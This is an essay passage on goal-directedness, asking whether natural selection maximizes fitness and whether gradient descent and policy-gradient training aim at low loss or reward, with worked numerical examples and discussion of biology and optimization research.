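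Nagel's later version makes an exception for any dependence that the system's own organization produces. This fits the governor, but it also fits the marble. If the bowl were smashed, the marble would no longer return when pushed, so the bowl's shape does the same job as the governor's linkage. The last reading requires the causal route from disturbance to correction to be complicated. Bedau answers with a system that is very complicated but has no goal, a pendulum that hangs from a second pendulum over an electromagnet, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

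Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value. If a marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, the marble's return would be good for the animal, and the marble would be part of a goal-directed system even though it moved exactly as before. On his view, gradient descent is part of a goal-directed system whenever people benefit from the low loss. But the view seems too strict in other cases, since a torpedo that kept homing in on ships after the war would still seem to be directed at a goal even if nobody benefited.

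Another response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed. Tugby asks why we shouldn't say that it is goal-directed to a lesser degree than a missile, and McShea does say so. Nagel had already considered this and rejected it, because nearly every process that settles into a stable state would then count as goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

### Guidance from outside

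McShea, a biologist at Duke University, and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock think that most accounts are wrong about where goal-directedness comes from. They think a goal-directed thing moves or changes inside a larger physical structure, a "field", that directs it. A sea turtle returns to breed on the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. If a current carries the turtle off course, the field is there too, so the turtle can correct its path. McShea, in *Teleology*, an online essay with the same title as Tugby's book, says that this removes the apparent magic of goals, because the field around the turtle guides it and nothing in the future has to act on it. McShea offers the field account as an empirical claim about all known goal-directed systems, not as a definition.

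He argues that the turtle's brain is essential but cannot guide the turtle without the magnetic field, because only the field contains information about where the turtle is. That may be right about the turtle's position, but it is less convincing about its goal. A turtle that hatched on another beach would use the same field to swim somewhere else, because the two turtles differ internally.

McShea applies the account to natural selection, contrary to most textbooks. In his view, a population's evolution is directed by the larger, more stable ecology it lives in, which he calls an "ecological field". His main example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar. It colonized the island of Aldabra, where there were probably no predators, and lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, rails arrived from Madagascar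 again and lost flight again. McShea counts this as a lineage reaching the same end from a new start. He insists that no intention guided it and that no such outcome is inevitable. He also accepts that he is restating natural selection, so agreeing with him that evolution is goal-directed gives no reason to expect it to do anything biologists had not already described.

The account fits gradient descent less well. McShea requires a field to be physical, and he excludes trends that arise purely from mathematical constraints. The landscape of hills and valleys that people often use to picture training is mathematical.

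### One parameter and one population

Take a model with one parameter, w, and loss L(w) = 2w², which is lowest at w = 0. The slope at w is 4w, so with step size η the update is

w ← w − η · 4w = (1 − 4η)w.

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.6. Starting from 1, w goes to 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.216. If someone then adds 2 to w, ten more steps bring it down to about 0.013. The run is plastic because it gets close to zero from any starting value, and persistent because it recovers from any push.

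In this example, descent settles at zero only if η is between 0 and 0.5. With η = 0.6, each step multiplies w by −1.4. Starting from 1, w goes to −1.4, 1.96, −2.74 and 3.84, and the loss almost doubles at every step. Rosenblueth and his colleagues described the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light. If it overshoots, it turns back too hard and overshoots by more, until it misses the light. They compared the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

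The second run may be directed at low loss and fail to reach it, or it may not be directed at low loss at all. A missile that follows a decoy was still directed at the aircraft, and a salmon may head for a stream that has dried up. Tugby and Okasha both treat such failures as a serious problem for Nagel's approach, because we can't tell which end behaviour was directed at if it never reaches one. One reply is that the missile *would* have hit the aircraft if there had been no decoy. But the run with η = 0.6 diverges from every starting value except exactly zero. From any other start, it would reach low loss only with a different step size, which would make it a different procedure.

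The run with η = 0.1 is like the marble. If the bowl is full of thick syrup, so that the marble's speed is roughly proportional to the slope beneath it, the marble follows the path that gradient descent takes when the steps are very small. But a marble released from rest cannot climb higher than where it started, because it lacks the energy. Gradient descent can climb if the step is too large, and it comes back to zero only because somebody chose a small enough one. In Nagel's terms, the code, rather than a law of nature, connects w with the next change in w, as the linkage does in a steam engine. Gradient descent therefore passes his later version of the orthogonality test, but so does the marble once we count the bowl as part of the system's organization.

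The descent responds only to the slope of the loss curve, so its end state is neither a particular value of w nor exactly low loss. If the lowest point of the curve moves from 0 to 5, w will move to 5, but on a flat stretch where the loss is high, w stops. Slope controls the movement here as light does for the plankton, and in both cases the benefit to somebody comes from something that usually goes with the signal. How often following the slope fails to reach low loss in models with billions of parameters is a separate question.

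A population can return to an equilibrium in much the same way. Suppose some animals carry a variant that lets them eat a seed the others can't, and the seed runs short when carriers are common. Carriers leave 1.5 − p descendants each, where p is their share of the population, and the others leave 1 each. The two types leave equal numbers of descendants per animal when p is 0.5. If carriers start at 10%, their share rises to about 31% after five generations and 45% after ten. If they start at 90%, their share falls to about 62% after five generations and 53% after ten. Near 50%, each generation closes about a quarter of the remaining gap. The best-known real case of a population held at such a mixture involves the gene for sickle-cell disease.

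This population is also plastic and persistent, but it is closer to the marble than to the governor because no part of it detects the carriers' share and responds to it. Individual animals find seeds or go hungry, and the share changes as a result.

### Whether there is one thing to be

Okasha doubts that goal-directedness is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that science discovers in nature rather than one that people impose. Biologists seldom use the term. Of the 14,105 articles he found with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, only 198 were in biology journals. The processes that philosophers call goal-directed are also very different from one another. We learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a salamander regrows a leg. All these processes may merely seem to us like the conscious pursuit of an end, in which case we project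 the goal onto them.

In both examples above, a deviation shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step, at least near the end state. But this is the mathematics of stable equilibria, which describes the marble equally well. It identifies a real and useful kind of process, but not the kind that Mayr and Nagel were looking for.

Okasha thinks the most promising objective account of goal-directedness is that an inner representation of the end, which need not be conscious, helps cause the process. For example, a system might represent its goal, compare that with its actual state and change the state to match. Supervised training is surprisingly close to this description, with the stored correct answer serving as the goal. One could therefore argue that the training procedure, as distinct from the model, literally aims to match the stored answers. The obvious reply is that those answers represent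 a goal only to the engineers who put them there. Gradient descent on the function 2w² stores no target, and neither does an evolving population.

"Aims at" is therefore literally true of some of these processes on some accounts. If plasticity and persistence are enough, the run with η = 0.1 aims at a low point of the loss and the population aims at an even mixture, but so does the marble, at the bottom of the bowl. On McShea's account, natural selection has goals in the same sense as a bacterium climbing a food gradient. None of these accounts mentions beliefs or desires, and the two examples show why having a goal in these senses doesn't imply either. Someone who wanted low loss and saw it double would take smaller steps, but the run with η = 0.6 continues with the same η because its rule never compares one loss with the next. The population also lacks foresight. Its members leave the most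 descendants on average, about 1.06 each, when carriers make up 25%, but as carriers increase from 10%, the population passes that share and continues to 50%, where the average is 1.

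## Whether natural selection maximizes fitness

The seed-eating population does not stop at the mixture with the highest average fitness. This counts against the strongest reading of "evolution wants fitness", on which selection drives fitness up to a maximum. Yet *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) notes that since the 1970s empirical biologists have routinely made a similar assumption, that selection leads organisms to act as if they were more or less maximizing their fitness. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* reports that most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption.

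One problem is that "selection maximizes fitness" can mean four things. It can refer to the mean fitness of a population or to the fitness of each organism in it. In either case, it can describe where the population ends up or the direction in which selection pushes it, which differ because a population can always move toward higher fitness without reaching the maximum. Birch distinguishes these four claims and concludes that theory alone does not establish any of them.

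### Wright's landscape

The American geneticist Sewall Wright gave biologists their usual picture of selection as hill climbing. In a 1932 paper, he drew a map of possible gene combinations, with contour lines showing fitness instead of height, on which selection moves a population uphill. Pigliucci (2008) recounts in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* that Wright drew the map because his mentor feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics.

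Even on Wright's map, selection does not find the highest point. He wrote that it would easily carry a species to the nearest peak, but that there might be countless higher peaks across the valleys. He saw the problem of evolution as how a species could get from a lower peak to a higher one. A planner would accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but selection does not take a species down into a valley to reach a higher peak. Wright proposed that chance could get a species across. If the species is divided into small local populations, random changes in gene frequency may carry one of them down across a valley. Selection then takes that population up the next hill, and its migrants spread the new combination of genes.

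The English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher argued with Wright about this for decades. In *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, Frank (2011) finds that they disagreed mainly about chance. Fisher agreed that gene frequencies fluctuate, but he thought changing conditions made them fluctuate in large populations too, so a species did not need small, isolated groups to reach new gene combinations.

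Pigliucci considers the fitness landscape a deeply flawed metaphor. Biologists have used it in two different ways, with each point representing either a single organism's gene combination or a whole population's gene frequencies. Wright also knew that a true map would need about 9,000 dimensions, where intuitions about hills are unreliable. With so many directions available, a population may be able to go around a valley instead of through it.

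Selection raises mean fitness to a peak in the simplest models, where one gene affects survival, mating is random and an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what others are like. With two genes, this can fail. Birch cites a 1964 model by P. A. P. Moran in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it in a different combination.

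### A population that selection makes worse off

The climbing picture fails even without sex if organisms affect one another's fitness. Suppose that some members of an asexual population are cooperators, who do something that benefits everyone at a cost to themselves, and that the rest are defectors, who take the benefit and pay nothing. Let p be the share of cooperators, and let the fitnesses be

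cooperators: 1 + 0.5p − 0.1
defectors: 1 + 0.5p.

A defector's fitness is always 0.1 higher than a cooperator's, so the cooperators' share of the population, p, always falls. Everyone's fitness falls with it. Mean fitness is 1 + 0.4p, which is 1.36 when 90% of the population cooperates. After 10 generations, 81% cooperate and mean fitness is about 1.33. After 29 generations, half cooperate and mean fitness is 1.2. Mean fitness approaches 1 as the cooperators die out.

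Selection alone, without mutation, chance or environmental change, takes the population from near its highest possible mean fitness to its lowest. Someone who assumed that selection maximizes mean fitness would predict universal cooperation, but the actual result is universal defection.

Each member of the final population still maximizes its fitness in one sense, because it does as well as it can given what the others are doing. Switching to cooperation would lower its fitness by 0.1 and add almost nothing in return. Economists call this state a Nash equilibrium. Birch points out that mean fitness is rarely maximized at a Nash equilibrium, and is sometimes at its minimum.

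### What Fisher's theorem covers

In 1930, Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He stated that the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time equals its genetic variance in fitness at that time. Geneticists now call this variance additive. It measures how much organisms differ in fitness when one adds up the average effects of their genes. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics and insisted that it was exact.

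For forty years nearly everyone read it as a claim about the whole change in mean fitness, and concluded that it was true only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, showed that Fisher had meant something narrower. One can divide the change in mean fitness into two parts. The first is the change that would have occurred if genes had become more or less common while their average effects on fitness stayed as they were. The second is everything else, which Fisher put down to changes in the environment. His theorem covers only the first part. In a version for separate generations, which Birch gives, it reads

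Δ_F W̄ = σ²_A / W̄,

where W̄ is mean fitness, σ²_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness and Δ_F W̄ is Fisher's part of the change.

This equation holds for the cooperators while their population declines. At p = 0.9, the two types differ in fitness by 0.1, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0009. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.36 gives Fisher's part, an increase of about 0.0007. It is positive because slightly fewer individuals now lose fitness by cooperating. In the same generation p falls from 0.9 to about 0.893, so everyone receives less help, which lowers mean fitness by about 0.0033. In total, mean fitness falls by about 0.0026.

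Fisher counted that loss of help as a deterioration of the environment, which he defined so broadly that even a change in gene proportions changed it. Price accepted that the theorem was correct on these terms, but he found it disappointing because it implies that selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. Since the standard keeps changing, these improvements need not accumulate, and he thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise. He wanted a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard, but none existed at the time.

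Frank is more sympathetic to Fisher, who had trained in mathematical physics. He thinks Fisher meant the theorem as a law about one force among many, which does not predict where a real population will go. Fisher also expected the other forces to cancel most of the gain. A species whose numbers kept growing would overrun the world, and one whose numbers kept shrinking would die out, so average growth must stay close to zero however much selection improves individuals. In 1941 Fisher objected that Wright's equation represented selection "as though it were governed by the average condition of the species", when it acts on individuals.

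Frank and Grafen treat Fisher's part as the part that selection causes. Birch does not, and the dispute is unresolved. The cooperator example supports Birch, because selection reduced the cooperators' share, and everyone received less help as a result. Okasha has suggested calling Fisher's part the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that selection cannot act in a constant environment in cases like this one, because its action changes the environment, in Fisher's broad sense of the word. The theorem is true, but it does not support the idea that selection drives mean fitness upward.

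### The best genotype that cannot breed true

Sickle-cell disease shows another way selection can fall short of maximizing fitness. A child inherits one copy of a haemoglobin gene from each parent. Where malaria is common, people with two ordinary copies are vulnerable to it, people with two sickle copies have a severe blood disease, and people with one of each are largely protected from malaria without having the blood disease. Illustrative fitnesses for these three genotypes are 0.9, 0.2 and 1, respectively.

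Let q be the share of sickle copies among all copies of the gene, and assume random mating. An ordinary copy is paired with another ordinary copy with probability 1 − q and with a sickle copy with probability q, so its carriers' average fitness is 0.9(1 − q) + q. For a sickle copy, the average is (1 − q) + 0.2q. The two averages are equal when q = 1/9, or about 11%. The share of sickle copies rises when q is below this value and falls when q is above it.

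At that point, about 79% of newly conceived children have two ordinary copies, 20% have one of each and a little over 1% have two sickle copies. Mean fitness is about 0.91, although people with one of each have a fitness of 1. If everyone had one of each, mean fitness would be 1 for a single generation. But on average, a quarter of their children would have two ordinary copies and a quarter would have two sickle copies, so the next generation's mean fitness would be 0.775.

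Selection does maximize mean fitness here, because 0.91 is the highest mean that any value of q can give under random mating, even though about four in five people lack the fittest genotype. With the cooperators, by contrast, the population ends up as badly off as possible even though every individual ends up doing the best it can. A general principle of fitness maximization would have to cover both cases.

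Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, has argued that such compromises are temporary. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops on its way to the terminus. A mutation that protected against malaria in every combination would spread, and the population would move on. This is plausible, but theory can't guarantee it. As Birch says, the right mutations have to occur, and the environment has to stay the same long enough for them to spread.

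### Grafen's links

The most ambitious defence of maximization is formal Darwinism, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen's years-long project to prove that selection leads individual organisms to act as if they were maximizing their fitness. In the project's later form, fitness means inclusive fitness, which weights effects on relatives by relatedness.

Grafen starts with an equation of Price's for evolutionary change. If p now stands for how much of some gene an individual carries and w for its number of offspring, then in the simplest case

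change in the average of p = Cov(w, p) / (average of w).

A gene becomes more common if individuals who carry more of it tend to have more offspring. Grafen then borrows a description of rational choice from economics, which consists of a set of options and a quantity to be made as large as possible. In his version, the options are the phenotypes an organism could feasibly have. (A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour.)

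He proves four links between the two. The central one is that all individuals behave optimally if and only if there are no fitness differences on which selection could act and no feasible new phenotype that selection would favour. Another is that when fitness varies in a population, every gene's frequency changes in proportion to the covariance between carrying that gene and fitness.

Birch accepts the proofs and asks what they show about populations that have stopped evolving. The sickle-cell population has stopped, yet its members differ in fitness and most could do better. A population made up entirely of people with one copy of each version of the gene has no differences in fitness and no room for improvement, yet it changes within a generation. So optimal behaviour and stable outcomes don't always occur together, though ecologists who assume optimal behaviour need them to. Grafen discussed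 these cases before Birch did.

The link about changing populations has a similar limitation, because genes that go with higher fitness may spread one after another without bringing organisms closer to an optimum. In side-blotched lizards, three types of male replace one another in a cycle, like the moves in rock-paper-scissors, because each does well when a different rival is common. The proofs also assume that there is no mutation and that all individuals face the same environmental challenges, and Grafen's own versions leave out cases in which a trait's success depends on how common it is.

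Okasha reviewed the same results in his 2018 book and reached a similar conclusion, that no general theorem justifies the claim that selection maximizes fitness. Wilson reports that Okasha therefore thinks biologists who treat traits as adaptations need evidence about those traits. Okasha denies that one can infer from the presence of selection that a trait will be a good one, but he does not deny that selection produces adaptations.

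### For the good of the species

Thinking of selection as a planner once led biologists to make specific predictions that were wrong. In the first half of the twentieth century, many wrote casually of traits that existed "for the good of the species". The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards developed this idea into a theory in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals hold back from breeding when their numbers threaten the food supply, and that gatherings such as the evening flights of starlings let them judge how numerous they are.

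Wynne-Edwards did offer a mechanism: groups without such restraint would exhaust their food and die out. But restrained breeders face the same problem as the cooperators. A bird that breeds at full rate leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so restraint declines within the group even though it benefits the group.

The American biologist George C. Williams made this case in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He accepted that selection among groups could occur, but thought it would usually be too weak to matter, because individuals die and reproduce much faster than groups do. He also warned against mistaking a lucky result for an adaptation of the group. A herd of deer may be fast because each deer is fast, in which case the herd's speed needs no separate explanation.

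Williams used sex ratios to test whether traits evolve for the good of the species. In most animals one male can fertilize many females, so a planner who wanted a species to multiply would produce few males. But suppose a population has 10 males and 90 females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has nine times as many offspring as the average female. Parents who produce sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the sexes are nearly equal in number and the advantage disappears. Fisher had given this explanation in 1930. Most species with separate sexes do produce about as many males as females, even though half of those males may contribute nothing to the growth of the population.

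Fisher's reasoning also accounts for many of the exceptions. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete with one another to mate with their own sisters, so a mother gains little from additional sons and produces mostly daughters.

### Wade's beetles

Selection among groups can be powerful if somebody imposes it, as the biologist Michael Wade did in "Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium" (1976). He started each population of flour beetles with 16 adults in a vial of flour. After 37 days he counted the adults and used them to start the next round.

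Wade ran several treatments, each with 48 populations. In one, he founded each new round from the most populous vials, starting as many populations as he could from the top vial before moving to the second. In another, he used the least populous vials. In a control treatment, every population founded exactly one successor, so selection could act among beetles within a vial but not among vials.

The treatments diverged within three or four rounds, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. The controls' average also fell over nine rounds, from more than 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributed this decline to selection among individual beetles. Some inbreeding probably contributed, since only 16 beetles founded each population, but the decline is at least consistent with selection for traits that help a beetle and harm its group.

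The treatment that favoured small populations is the best-known part of the experiment. Wade's tests traced the differences in population size partly to changes in cannibalism. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young, so more cannibalism leaves fewer adults in a vial on day 37, as laying fewer eggs would. Wynne-Edwards's work suggests that the beetles would lay fewer eggs.

Wade found changes in fecundity, development time and body weight as well as cannibalism, so lower fertility may have been part of the response. Popular accounts sometimes leave this out and say that the beetles became cannibals instead of restraining themselves. Wade selected populations by their number of adults, regardless of how they reached that number. Someone who imagined selection as a humane experimenter trying to control the population would have had no reason to think of cannibalism.

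### No looking ahead

In all these cases, what spreads depends on present differences in reproduction. A variant that is harmful now gets no advantage from the fact that it would be useful after three more mutations, and a useful variant can spread even if it will cause trouble later.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which helps control the larynx (voice box), is a standard anatomical example. On the left side of a mammal's body, it runs from the brain down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and comes back up to the larynx. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long, though the brain and the larynx are close together.

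The route has a historical explanation. In the fish-like ancestors of mammals, the corresponding nerve ran behind an artery on its way to the gills, a fairly direct path. As necks lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve along. Each small increase in length did little harm, while a direct route would have required the embryo to grow the nerve on the other side of the artery. Perhaps no mutation ever did that without damaging something else. An engineer could have rerouted the nerve, but selection could act only on existing embryos and their slight variants.

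### Where maximization predicts well

Many traits of organisms are nonetheless close to the best available. Birch suggests that if selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions, as sceptics argue, then those conditions probably held while these traits evolved. The value of the trait must not depend much on how common it is, there must be ample heritable variation, including variants near the optimum, the environment must stay stable long enough for those variants to spread, and the genetics must allow the best phenotype to breed true.

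The mating of yellow dung flies comes close to meeting these conditions. In the 1970s the biologist Geoffrey Parker studied males that wait for females at fresh cowpats. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilizes, but each additional minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another mate. Finding a female and guarding her while she lays takes about 156 minutes. From these figures, Parker calculated that a male would fertilize the most eggs per minute by copulating for 41 minutes, and the average he observed was about 36 minutes.

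The prediction is good but not perfect, and biologists who use this method don't expect perfection. Gardner (2019) stresses in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that biologists can calculate a trait's optimum without claiming that the trait has reached it. The calculation narrows many possibilities to a definite prediction, which observation can then contradict. Gardner also thinks people solve such problems more easily by thinking of organisms as agents with goals than by following gene frequencies.

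That is a good defence of a method, and it is compatible with everything the population geneticists have proved. But as Gardner insists, the biologist must specify whose fitness the calculation is supposed to maximize. For the population of cooperators and defectors, maximizing the group's mean fitness wrongly predicts that everyone will cooperate, while maximizing each individual's fitness, given what the others do, correctly predicts that nobody will.

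## What gradient descent does with loss and reward

Whether gradient descent minimizes loss is easier to check than whether selection maximizes fitness, because anyone can run the update rule and record what happens. The rule, w ← w − η∇L(w), uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters. In the one-parameter examples, the loss had a single lowest point, so a successful run could end in only one place. Neural networks often have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data, in which case a great many parameter settings fit it equally well.

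### Two parameters and a curve of solutions

Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is supposed to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared error is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, a curve that includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25). The slope is 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ for w₁ and 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ for w₂. When the steps are very small, w₁² and w₂² change by equal amounts, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant. Descent ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0.5, 0.5), where this difference is 0, and near (2.06, 0.49) if it starts from (2, 0), where the difference is 4.

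Both runs reach zero loss, so "gradient descent aims at low loss" describes them equally well and does not predict which model we will get. The starting point determines that, and engineers usually pick it at random. The two models give the same output for every input, but they are not equally robust. Lowering w₂ by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.01 at (1, 1) and to about 0.04 at (2.06, 0.49).

In other cases, models with the same training loss behave differently. Suppose a model adds w₁ times one feature to w₂ times another, and in every training example both features are 1 and the correct output is 1. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and each step of gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount. Descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while descent from (0.6, −0.4) ends at (1, 0). Given a new example with only the first feature, the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.

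Descent can also stall. In the product model, a run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) moves ever more slowly towards (0, 0), where both slopes are zero and the loss is still 1. A run that starts slightly to one side eventually passes that point and reaches zero loss. The rule depends only on the slopes, so at (0, 0) it produces no change even though a better solution exists nearby.

### What the size of a step adds

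Real training takes steps of a definite size, which changes where the product model ends up. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − 4η²L. With tiny steps that factor is almost exactly 1, but larger steps bring the two parameters closer to equal while any loss remains. The following runs all start from (2, 0). Curvature means how steeply the loss bends upward at the end point, in its sharpest direction.

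| Step size η | Loss at successive steps | End point | Curvature there | 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very small | falls smoothly from 1 | (2.06, 0.49) | 8.9 | very large |
| 0.2 | 1, 0.36, 0.18, 0.03, … | (1.83, 0.55) | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1, 1.96, 2.18, 0.60, 0.25, 0.02, … | (1.03, 0.97) | 4.0 | 6.7 |

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, studied the same kind of two-parameter model and worked out a general account of the effect. Regularization is anything that favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, and engineers often add it deliberately, as an extra term in the loss. Barrett and Dherin showed that finite steps have a similar effect without any added term. Gradient descent follows the smooth downhill path of a modified loss,

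L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

more closely than it follows that of L itself. The second term is the squared steepness of the loss, so it acts as a penalty on steep places. After one step, the gap between gradient descent and the smooth path is proportional to η² for the original loss and only to η³ for the modified one. In the product model the modified loss comes to L(1 + η(w₁² + w₂²)), which explains why larger steps lead to smaller parameters.

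The penalty is a mathematical description of the effect of finite steps. The program never computes it, so flatness is not a second aim of gradient descent. The penalty is also zero wherever the slope is zero, so it doesn't favor any point on the zero-loss curve over another. It changes the route, which happens to end in a flatter place. Barrett and Dherin add that the penalty doesn't help descent escape from a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall.

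They also tested the idea on image classifiers, and the networks trained with larger steps had smaller slopes and made fewer mistakes on new images. In one experiment they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, and accuracy on new images rose by more than 12%. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to the usual practice of computing each step from a small batch of examples. There the penalty applies to the slopes of the individual batches, and when batches are small its strength depends on the ratio of step size to batch size.

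### Training at the edge of stability

In the run with η = 0.3, the loss more than doubled before it fell because the curvature exceeded the limit in the last column of the table. On a bowl-shaped loss, descent settles only if the curvature is below 2/η, and above that each step overshoots by more than the last. The earlier example with loss 2w² had a curvature of 4, so it diverged with η = 0.6. The product model has a curvature of about 9 near (2.06, 0.49), above the limit of about 6.7 for η = 0.3, so the run left that region and ended in a flatter one. Barrett and Dherin found that with very large steps, their model either diverged or ended near a minimum that was highly sensitive to the starting point.

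Large networks reach this limit by themselves. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run of an image classifier trained on all its data at every step, with η = 0.01. The highest curvature, called the sharpness, rises for about 2,900 steps until it reaches 2/η, or 200. The parameters then jump from side to side across a valley in the loss, a little further each time, and the loss rises. The sharpness then drops below 200 and the jumps shrink, although the standard theory predicts that the run will diverge. The sharpness rises again and stays close to 200 for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuates in the short term but falls over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

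The jumps themselves bring the sharpness down. Let w̄ be the middle of the valley, u the direction across it, S the sharpness and x the distance from the middle. The gradient at that distance is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term changes sign as the parameters jump from one side to the other, so over time it cancels out. The last term doesn't cancel out, because x² is positive on both sides. Each step therefore also moves the parameters a little towards lower sharpness, and wider jumps move them more.

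Cohen and colleagues averaged out the jumps to get a smooth path, the central flow. They proved that the loss never rises along this path, which stays out of the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In experiments on several kinds of network, the path predicted where training went. The penalty on steepness improved predictions slightly while training was stable but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the error arises. So "the loss goes down" describes the averaged path better than the individual steps, and the path itself depends on the step size.

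The original derivation of the central flow was informal. Berthier's *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derived it as a formal limit of gradient descent for losses with very sharp valleys. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended it to methods with momentum, including Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, and linked it to a second model that follows how the jumps grow and shrink instead of averaging them away.

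This makes it hard to infer the aim of training from its behaviour. Cohen and colleagues describe the control of sharpness as negative feedback, which is what the founders of cybernetics looked for in purposive behaviour. If the sharpness rises above 2/η, where η is the step size, it comes back down, and if it falls below, it usually rises again. By that test, a sharpness of 200 qualifies as the goal of the run at least as well as low loss does. But nobody wanted that sharpness, which resulted from someone choosing a step size of 0.01.

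Until recently, most of this evidence came from small image classifiers. Two studies from 2026 examined language models trained with Adam on batches of text. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters. They then restarted training from saved points, using a simplified, bowl-shaped version of the loss, and varied the step size and batch size to see which changes made training diverge. They conclude that most language-model training takes place at an edge of stability. The step size sets the limit when batches are large, and the noise from sampling batches sets it when they are smaller.

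Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested models with up to 787 million parameters and found that training often, but not always, occurs at the edge of stability. Training was not at the edge when the step size became small enough, as it often does late in training, or when batches were below a certain size. Part of the disagreement is about method. Cai and colleagues varied only the step size, and Meterez and colleagues object that this cannot separate instability due to large steps from instability due to noise. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither result is certain to apply to those.

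Cai and colleagues also found that in every language-model run the loss curved downwards in some directions, so none of the runs had reached even a local minimum. The runs made the loss low, and they ended when the engineers stopped them.

### The action nobody tried

For reinforcement learning, people usually name reward as the aim. The model's policy, π, gives each possible action a probability. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the model takes an action a, receives a reward R, and the training program applies

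θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a),

where θ stands for the parameters, α for the learning rate and ∇log π(a) for the direction that makes the action more probable.

Connecting this rule with maximizing reward has a good mathematical basis, because the update, averaged over all the actions the model might take, points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. But a real run contains only the actions the model happened to take.

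Suppose action A has a reward of 1 and action B has a reward of 100. The model has one parameter, the logarithm of the odds of choosing B, and starts with a 1% chance of choosing B. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, trying B once adds 9.9 to the parameter and raises that chance to 99.5%. Trying A once subtracts 0.001 and makes B slightly less likely. The chance that B never comes up in the first 100 attempts is about 38%. In that case, those attempts go exactly as they would have if B's reward had been a million or zero.

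If the probability of B were exactly zero, B would drop out of the average update too. Theorists often exclude this case by assumption. For example, *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses language models assuming that a reference policy, from which training penalizes departures, gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. But that probability may be very small. In the usual setup for problems that a program can check, which *ReSyn* (2026) and *F-GRPO* (2026) describe, the model writes several answers and only those answers receive rewards. If one answer in a thousand is correct and the model writes eight, the chance that all eight are wrong is more than 99%. When all eight are wrong, their scores are the same, so methods that subtract the group's average reward make no change.

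A network uses the same parameters for many answers, so an update that makes one answer more probable may do the same for similar answers that have not been tried. The reward those untried answers would have received does not affect the update, which can also make a good answer less probable.

Language models show signs of this dependence on what they already do. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that with current training of this kind, a model can become more reliable at problems it could already solve but lose access to other correct solutions. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a simple case in which such training provably gets stuck if the original model is poor. Faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer by luck and earns reward. If the model seldom takes the right first step, that step brings no clear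 advantage, and training may reinforce the faulty reasoning instead.

### Programs that look for reward

Other programs do compute which action would bring the most reward. The simplest method, known as best-of-n, has a language model write n answers, uses a second model to predict the reward for each, and returns the answer with the highest predicted reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches through possible continuations before each move and favours moves that lead to positions from which it predicts a win.

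If such a planner must choose between A and B, and its reward model predicts 1 for A and 100 for B, it chooses B even if it has never tried B before. If someone edits the prediction for B to 0, the planner switches to A without further training. The simple policy would keep choosing whatever past updates had made probable. "Aims at reward" therefore describes a computation in the planner. The program represents possible outcomes, ranks them by predicted reward and acts on the ranking, which comes close to what Okasha considers the most promising account of a goal.

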